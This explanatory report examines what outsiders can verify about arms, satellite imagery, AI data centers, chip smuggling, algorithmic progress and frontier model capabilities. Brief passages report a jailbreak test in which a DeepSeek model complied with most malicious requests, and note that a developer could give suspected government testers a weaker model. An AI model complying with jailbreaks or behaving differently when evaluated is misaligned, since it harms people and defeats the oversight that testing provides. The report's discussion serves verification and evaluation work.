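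| Notifications when, for example, a missile left a factory or changed base | Russia in February 2023, the United States that June | Some movements, if a satellite passes at the right time |
| Radio data from up to five missile tests a year | 2023 | Not the data, although other sensors can follow the flight |
| Ban on interfering with or hiding from the other side's satellites | February 5, 2026 | Nothing, because the ban was what protected their view |

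Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. These announcements reduce the risk that Washington will mistake a test for an attack, but they do not reveal how many warheads the missiles in Russia's silos carry.

Suppose a country has 100 missiles that can each carry four warheads, and claims to have put one on each. It could add 300 warheads, and satellite images would show no difference once the silos were closed. If it overloaded only a third of the missiles, an inspector who opened one at random would have a one-in-three chance of finding extra warheads. Ten random inspections would have less than a 2 percent chance of missing the cheating.

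American assessments became less certain without inspections. In its report on 2024, the State Department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit all year. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit slightly for part of the year but saw no large-scale breach. Other intelligence was therefore still good enough to detect a major buildup, the more important task, but not to settle a dispute over a few dozen warheads.

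Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on arms control agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. Withdrawing is more honest, but it can remove the means of detecting violations. If a country stays in an agreement and cheats in secret, inspectors may still be there to catch it.

### Forged images

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, people shared a picture that appeared to show an Israeli F-35 fighter shot down in the desert. It was a crude fake. The people standing near the wreck were as large as the vehicles, and the sand showed no sign of a crash.

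Fake satellite images are harder to judge by eye, because few viewers know what a base should look like from above. In March 2026 the Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper, posted a before-and-after pair that supposedly showed the destruction of an American radar in Qatar. Researchers found that the "after" image was an older Google Earth picture of a base in Bahrain, altered with AI. A row of cars stood in the same positions in the original and the altered version. Amir Farhand, the founder of an Australian satellite mapping platform, told the BBC there had been "a massive spike in fake satellite imagery during this conflict".

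The restrictions on genuine images made such fakes harder to expose. The best way to check a suspicious picture is to compare it with a reliable image of the same place from the same day, which Planet could normally have supplied.

Images published by a government at war can also be real. That spring, Iranian state-affiliated media published satellite images of damage at American bases. Washington Post reporters compared them with older Planet images to check the buildings, and with Sentinel-2 images to check whether anything had changed since. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, reports that the reporters located 128 of the Iranian images and checked 109 against Sentinel-2. A 30-meter-wide building is only three pixels wide in a Sentinel-2 image, enough to show that it had burned but not what had hit it. The check was convincing because Iran did not control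 the European archive of Sentinel-2 images.

The reporters found 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 sites, far more than Washington had acknowledged. Iran's pictures were genuine, but they were poor evidence of its weapons' accuracy because Iran had an obvious reason to publish its hits and not its misses. The pictures also left out ten damaged structures that the reporters found in older Planet images.

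### Which closures can be undone

Planet's satellites had never stopped taking pictures, so the company could reopen its archive in July, and historians of the war may eventually lose little. But Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people are still arguing about what happened. The pictures restored in July came up to four months too late for that.

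CNKI could restore foreign accounts quickly too, but readers would not know whether officials had removed anything in the meantime. The lapse in inspections is the hardest to repair. If American inspectors return to Russian bases, they can count the warheads on a missile that day, but not those it carried in 2024. Without several years of declarations and notifications, they will also find it harder to tell whether they should already have known about a stored missile.

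The United States, China and Russia lose least from most of these closures, because they have their own satellites and spies. Smaller governments can buy satellites, but Kelevitch doubts that the Gulf states' recent efforts have made them independent. Common Space, a nonprofit, hopes to launch a satellite for journalists and aid workers, and is looking for a country outside American control to base it in.

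People in Iran were among the worst affected. Their government had already imposed a near-total internet blackout, so few could send out videos of the bombing. Volunteers who verify reports from war zones then lost the satellite images they would have used to check the videos that did get out (Michigan Public, 2026).

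## Finding and measuring AI data centers from outside

A large AI data center is harder to hide than a trade table or a satellite archive. It occupies a big building for years, can draw as much electricity as a city, and releases nearly all of that energy as heat. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes such sites as "costly to conceal". Analysts who know where a site is can estimate its power from a good picture and then, more roughly, how many chips it holds. They are much worse at finding sites they haven't been told about.

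### Reading a site from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains what to look for in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better. An analyst starts with the main hall, which is usually the largest building and has a flat, pale roof. A warehouse looks similar but is surrounded by trucks and loading bays instead of heavy electrical equipment.

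An analyst next looks for the substation, which receives electricity from the grid and changes its voltage. In the United States it is usually an open gray lot with transformers and thin steel frames, while in China and the Gulf it may be inside a building. Backup generators, mostly diesel, are long boxes in rows beside the hall. Some sites also have gas turbines, which are larger and have round exhaust stacks.

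The cooling equipment is the most useful clue. Cooling towers, which get rid of heat by evaporating water, look like blocks with a few large fans on top. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public database of AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, the combination of cooling equipment, generators and a substation distinguishes a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

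Pictures taken during construction can reveal what the roof later hides. The foundations sometimes show how the builders will arrange the rows of computer racks. A finished building may still be empty, so analysts also look for signs that it is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia where the fans on some cooling towers had colored smears in satellite images. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so only a turning fan leaves a smear. In March 2026, water vapor was visible above the towers of one building at Horinger. Another building had no vapor and a crane over it, so Epoch's analysts counted only the first as fully operating.

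### From fans to chips

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a site's cooling capacity is a guide to its power. "We focus on cooling because it's a very useful clue," an Epoch researcher says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its size and its fans. The analysts then calculate

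IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

IT power is the power available to the computers. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The number of chips is then

chips = IT power / (power per chip × equipment overhead),

where the equipment overhead allows for the rest of each server and the network.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch's analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the cooling water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversions.

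Estimating computing capacity from power is less certain, because sites with the same power could look the same from above but hold different chips. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power, and its IT equipment draws 1.74 times as much power as the chips alone, a ratio Epoch uses for some servers. If each chip draws 1,000 watts, the site can run about 57,000 chips. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, that is about 144,000 H100-equivalents. If the owner had installed H100s instead, which draw 700 watts each, the same power would run only about 82,000 of them.

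Unless a company has disclosed its chips, Epoch infers the type from what the owner was buying at the time. Epoch AI's current database and the entries for Horinger and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* show how much the type matters:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
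| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | Google | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2 but about a quarter less compute. At Horinger, Epoch also had to allow for empty racks. It used a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent, but that figure covers the whole surrounding district and may not be right for Huawei's buildings.

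In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking compute. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their view, it is difficult to determine from the images the number of chips, their type or the power they consume. Epoch has since answered much of the objection about power. It thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. This may be optimistic for unfamiliar designs, because Epoch adjusted the model to fit some of the values it was checked against. The estimates are also of capacity, of which data centers typically use only 60 to 80 percent on average. Heim and Pilz's doubts about the number and type of chips still hold wherever there are no sales records or company statements to supplement the images.

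Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch's analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans, and the model doesn't cover them. Combining several sources is safer than relying on one. Epoch had six estimates for the buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

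### Checking what companies say

In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman and would have it running by the third quarter of 2025. A free European satellite image taken the day before the announcement confirmed that work had begun, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. A picture from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists concluded that the steel could not have been ready. Pictures from late May and June are stronger evidence because they show foundation work still under way after the announcement. The apparent steel frame was nearing completion only in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the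 company's own schedule had slipped too, since its April statement gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase.

The Federation also examined Colossus, the first large data center of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published a Google Earth image on which it labeled one substation as 8 megawatts and the site of a future one as 150 megawatts. A third substation, about as large as the 150-megawatt one, appeared later, so the analyst inferred that it had a similar capacity. The utility's plans confirmed this, for a total supply of about 300 megawatts.

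Epoch's cooling method gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts for the same site. The published figure of 300 megawatts falls within that range, but the range is too wide for this to be a demanding test. The Federation's analyst had also worked on Epoch's images of Colossus, which makes the comparison less independent. The substations gave a better estimate here because the utility had already said how much power one of them could supply.

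Pictures gave clearer evidence about the gas turbines. According to the Federation, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but photographs taken from a plane showed 35 by April 2025. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra ones. In July the authorities approved 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Turbines are large enough to count in pictures, and the count could be checked against the number in the permit. A government checking a rival's data centers might not be able to see permits or fly over the site.

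### Finding a site that nobody has announced

Ajman and Colossus were well known before anyone measured them. The Federation warns that satellite images are not well suited to finding unknown data centers, because the buildings can be too generic to recognize.

Epoch usually begins its search for a data center with company announcements, news reports, social media posts or other databases. For example, it learned from The New York Times that Amazon was building in Mississippi. Its staff searched pictures of Madison County, noticed a large area of cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio.

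Epoch AI's database of frontier data centers covered 13 American sites when it opened in November 2025. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimated that the database covered about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, or about 15 percent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) also treats 15 percent as the share covered, but applies it to a later total of 20.2 million, of which 2.5 million would be only 12 percent.

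Coverage has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44 percent across 86 sites in September 2026, and by December 3 the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Total compute has grown too, so the amount that Epoch has not located is almost certainly larger than a year ago. Most of it may not be secret, because Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and many smaller or older ones may be easy to find.

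### How small a site can satellites detect?

Koopmanschap and Barten agree with Parshall that satellites can reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs heavy cooling equipment that would be unusual on such a small building. Smaller sites can use cooling equipment that hospitals, hotels and offices also have.

Koopmanschap and Barten base this limit on one 2025 study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that judges whether a building is a data center. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and a program that recognized half of all small data centers would still miss all four about one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the study does not establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

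The limit also depends on how efficient the chips are. A site with less efficient chips needs more power for the same amount of compute, so it is easier to detect. At the ratio of power to compute for Horinger in the table, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 21 megawatts.

Nothing above accounts for an owner who tries to hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 20,000-chip site described earlier, though they say researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment. One proposed agreement would require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100s, far too small for a satellite to pick out.

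### A thousand wrong leads

Suppose a country has one hidden AI data center among a million buildings, and a program always flags it but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. The program will produce about 1,000 wrong leads, and each flagged building will have only a 0.1 percent chance of being the data center. At $1,000 for a sharp image of each, a government could check them all for about $1 million. But sharper images would not settle every case, and no country is likely to let inspectors into hundreds of its buildings on such weak evidence.

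Electricity records could remove many of the leads, because AI data centers draw a large, steady load day and night. If the records show this pattern for 90 percent of hidden sites and 20 percent of wrong leads, about 200 wrong leads remain. The 20 percent is deliberately high because a program that looks for heavy cooling will tend to flag factories and cryptocurrency mines, many of which also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

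Sales records could narrow the list further. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, and that the suppliers of these components keep records. If such records pointed to 70 percent of hidden sites and 5 percent of the remaining wrong leads, about ten wrong leads would be left. But the chance that the hidden site was still on the list would be only 63 percent (0.9 × 0.7). Analysts who require a lead to match every clue may therefore discard the building they are looking for, so it's better to rank the leads than to eliminate them.

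An informant can be more useful at the start of a search than at the end. If someone at a construction firm names a district with 5,000 buildings, the same program will wrongly flag only about five of them. Epoch found Amazon's buildings in Mississippi in much the same way, using a newspaper instead of an informant.

A rival government is unlikely to share its electricity records. Thermal images might partly replace them, because a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at resolutions of up to 3.5 meters, enough to distinguish neighboring large buildings. The Federation considers its use on data centers a subject for future research.

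### Following the chips

Outsiders can also estimate who owns AI chips from sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides chip companies' revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch divides that half among Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's spending on equipment.

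Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15.7 million traceable chips out of 20.2 million comes from these data. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to unspecified Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. The figures are probably in H100-equivalents, not individual chips, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes 1 million H100-equivalents as around 5 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

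Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is too loose to be of much use, because a cluster that size would be about as large as Colossus 2 and very hard to miss from the air. The accounting is also fragile. According to the changelog, a mistake involving Oracle's chips inflated the total until April 2026 by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about as many as they expect to remain unaccounted for.

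Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is or who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies, and that American companies often build data centers abroad. Customs records are more useful for locating chips, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses them to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

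### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have supplied some of the demand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news reports allege were diverted or went missing by the end of 2025. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of these. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, although the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could account for at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case had been proved in court when Epoch made its estimate.

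To estimate the total from known cases, Epoch had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, and they were a quarter of all the smuggled chips, the total would be 600,000. It would be 1.5 million if they were a tenth, and fewer than 190,000 if they were 80 percent. Epoch's central guess was about a quarter, partly because investigators detect a similar share of tax evasion.

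Epoch also estimated the total by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. This method gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 530,000 from the diversion method. Combining the two produced an estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined estimate would be about a third of China's compute. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk were broadly similar, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk and Epoch both borrowed from the think tank's work.

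Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap well. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so importers there had less reason to disguise them than exporters in Malaysia did. But the gap does not prove smuggling, because customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently.

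### American permits and Chinese announcements

Outsiders know far more about American data centers, largely because their owners need permission from local authorities. A site with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, and the application may list the number and size of the generators, the planned buildings and the owner. Tax agreements, utility filings and lawsuits provide more details. These documents can reveal a site's planned size before there is anything to photograph, although plans change.

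Companies try to limit what the public learns about their data centers. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes an NBC News review of more than 30 proposed data centers in 14 states. In most cases, local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. A separate study found such agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers. In Mason County, Kentucky, an unnamed company offered a farmer $10 million for 250 acres, and the authorities refused requests for records of the project. But filings by the regional power cooperative showed that a new customer wanted to connect a 2.2-gigawatt data center. Near Tucson, Arizona, a leak to a local news outlet revealed another secret project, and a county memo that NBC News obtained through a records request named Amazon as the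 company behind it.

Such agreements mostly delay disclosure and hide the company's name, but they don't hide the building once work begins. Companies say they need secrecy to protect their plans from competitors. Publicity can also bring physical danger. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East on March 1, 2026, and Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military operations.

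Outsiders have fewer documents about data centers in China and depend more on satellite images and official announcements. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, and left China out of a chart of planned clusters because it had too little information. Some plans are public in outline, but with far less detail than an American permit would provide. For example, Forkast reports that the AI company DeepSeek is planning a one-gigawatt data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, where there are already about 89 data centers.

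Estimates of China's total compute vary with what analysts count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares figures that two colleagues calculated without seeing each other's results. One analyst added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other started from the work that Chinese AI companies do and got about 2.8 million, but admitted to a lot of guesswork and thought both figures could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out. Epoch's figures imply a little under 2 million at the end of 2025, but they leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

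Horinger is one of the better-documented Chinese sites. Epoch had seven high-resolution images of it by August 2026, and could also use reports of a groundbreaking ceremony and of the type of chips planned for one building. In September a local government announced that another building had completed a filing for final acceptance. Epoch used this notice to estimate that the building would start operating in December and raise the site's compute to 104,000 H100-equivalents. If local officials stopped publishing such notices, analysts could still photograph the cooling towers, but they would have to wait until the fans were running to tell that a building was in use.

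## What data centers do not show: how capable the AI is

An analyst who has counted the cooling towers at Horinger can estimate how much compute Huawei has there, but not how good a model its customers could train with it. More compute generally produces better models, so the amount of compute is a reasonable but rough guide to what a developer can achieve. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on an index that combines many tests has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch fits a single growth rate, fivefold a year, to the training compute of leading language models since 2020, so faster growth in compute probably does not explain the faster rise in scores.

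### More from the same chips

Researchers describe the benefit of better methods as effective compute, which is the training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Suppose a developer may use no more than 10²⁶ calculations for a training run, and its methods become twice as efficient every year. After three years, a run at the same limit would be equivalent to one that used 8 × 10²⁶ calculations with the original methods, but satellite images of the site would show no change.

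The real rate is probably higher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates and got a gain of about 2.5 times a year. The most heavily weighted estimate uses data from *The Price of Progress* (2025) on what customers pay to run open models. With cheaper hardware factored out, the computation needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year (90 percent interval 1.5 to 6.8). This measures the computation for running models, not training them, but an older estimate for training was similar.

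Other estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10 times a year and an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* follows the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. This table shows how much the choice matters if training efficiency improves at each rate:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Effective training under a fixed limit after three years |
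|---|---|---|
| Innovations that help equally at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09× | 1.3× |
| Simple doubling, as in the example | 2× | 8× |
| Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 2.5× | 16× |
| Training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 20× |
| Running open models | 3.2× | 33× |
| Ho's best guess | 10× | 1,000× |
| Cheapest model to reach an existing level | 60× | About 200,000× |

The lowest figure comes from experiments in which researchers retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer that cannot do larger training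 runs would benefit less from such innovations, so even the eightfold gain in the example could be too high. But the paper extrapolated to 10²³ calculations from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸, and the experiments did not include improvements in data.

Ho thinks data may explain much of the gain. A gain of 10 times a year would amount to a millionfold improvement over the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which seems far too large to come from the differences in their design. Over the same period, developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text and examples written for particular tasks, and they spend billions of dollars on this.

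Developers can also devote more compute to running the model. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, and usually does better on hard problems when it has longer to work. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. GPT-5 was still more capable.

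A developer can save even more compute through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's performance for about 3 percent of the training compute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Such a campaign leaves traces in the victim's customer records, which satellite images don't show.

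Anyone who steals a model's weights does not have to train the model, and needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

Compute is therefore a better guide to who can reach a new level of capability first than to who can reach it later. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that governments would have to keep lowering any limit on training compute as methods improved.

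### DeepSeek in January 2025

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. DeepSeek had already published much of the information that alarmed investors.

In May 2024, DeepSeek described a design that made its models cheap to run. In August it described its parent fund's cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and in November it let people try a preview of R1. In December it published the weights of V3, the model underlying R1, with a technical report. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this came to $5.6 million. The report stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators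 compared it with American companies' entire budgets.

Outsiders could check whether the figure was physically possible. Training takes about six calculations per active weight for each token, a word or piece of a word. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Dividing by the reported chip-hours gives about 330 trillion calculations per second for each chip, which is quite plausible because it is a third of the H800's top speed at the usual 16-bit precision. Anyone could confirm the number of weights from the published file, but not the number of tokens or how many failed runs came first.

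Satellites would have helped little. By the power ratios used earlier for data centers, 2,048 such chips and their servers would draw about 2.5 megawatts, well below the roughly 10 megawatts at which a site becomes easy to detect. Almost everything outsiders knew about the run came from the company that did it.

The main surprise was how quickly DeepSeek had learned to train a reasoning model. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but DeepSeek published a fairly simple one that relied mostly on rewarding the model for correct answers, as checked by a program. The low cost was less surprising. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that month that V3 was roughly in line with the existing decline in costs, and that people should have paid attention to it in December. Amodei was also defending American export controls at the time, but the efficiency estimates above support his point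 about cost.

Other questions remained in dispute:

- **Chips.** SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including versions that were legal to sell to China. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that the company had also obtained H100s despite the export ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.
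- **Cost.** SemiAnalysis put the company's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in the journal Nature that turning V3 into R1 had cost only $294,000 more. Both could be right, because one figure covers a whole company's equipment and the other a single stage of training.
- **Copying.** OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that V3's web data contained text written by OpenAI's models.

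### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can learn the most about a model if they can download its weights, less if the developer only sells access, and very little if the developer has not released it.

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Moonshot says that removing material about cyberattacks from the training data cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Anyone with enough chips can now repeat such a test, or train the model on the missing material to see how easily the ability returns.

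Governments do this kind of testing too. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which it had run on its own machines. The best American model in the comparison solved over 20 percent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The Commerce Department also promotes American AI, so it had an interest in the result, but skeptics can check it because the models' weights are public.

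Even when a tester has the weights, a poor score does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because another tester may get a higher score with better instructions or software tools. The weights also do not show how much the developer spent, what data it used or what it is training next.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max that November and said it rivaled the best American models, but did not release the weights. Customers can test its answers but cannot retrain it. If it refuses a dangerous question, they may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the information or a filter blocked the answer. The company can also change the model without notice, or give suspected government testers a weaker one.

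When a model is secret, analysts can sometimes try to rebuild it. In August 2023 researchers in Berkeley found 608 labeled images of American and allied warships on a public website for AI developers. The labels marked the radars and missile launchers of ships that use the American Aegis combat system. The collection was called *Zhousidun*, the Chinese name for Aegis, and the account that posted it appeared to belong to ShanghaiTech University.

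Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, used the images to train a popular public object-recognition model. It scored 0.93 out of 1 on images set aside from the same collection. The researchers then built a more realistic computer scene of a destroyer at sea, and the score fell to 0.45. The model found only 26 percent of the radars and launchers, although 87 percent of its detections were correct. When the ship was viewed from above, as a satellite would see it, the model found 18 percent.

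Gupta and colleagues concluded that no military was likely to use such a model as it was, but that a few better images could make it much stronger. The test therefore shows what anyone could do with those 608 images and public software, not what China's navy can do. The researchers could not tell whether the images came from a military project or from a student. The method is useful when someone leaks the data by mistake, which is rare.

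### What METR found inside Anthropic

People inside a company can see much more. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI in research, but they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

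METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's main measurement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research explained about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

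Outsiders could easily have missed the change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. However, when METR includes models from all developers, its estimate falls to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests.

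Access also showed that an accurate public statement can leave out something important. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

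The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that it had relied on this evidence, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing.

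In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tried to work out what the published result implied. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Progress depends on compute and better methods. If total progress doubles while compute grows at its usual rate, methods must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes research labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery without more compute takes 2² = 4 times as much labor, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much. Cotra therefore estimated that the result was equivalent to having four to nine times as much labor, or perhaps ten times, since the easiest discoveries had already been made.

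Anthropic employees had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits the estimate quite well. But the estimate depends heavily on the share of the result attributed to labor, an assumption that outsiders cannot check. If labor accounts for half the result, a 2.5-fold increase in discovery implies 2.5², or about 6, times as much labor. If labor accounts for only a third, the figure is 2.5³, or about 16.

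### A discovery without the details

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, so no outside tester could have known that the models had this ability. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose which cryptography was affected, their methods, or the exact dates of the discoveries.

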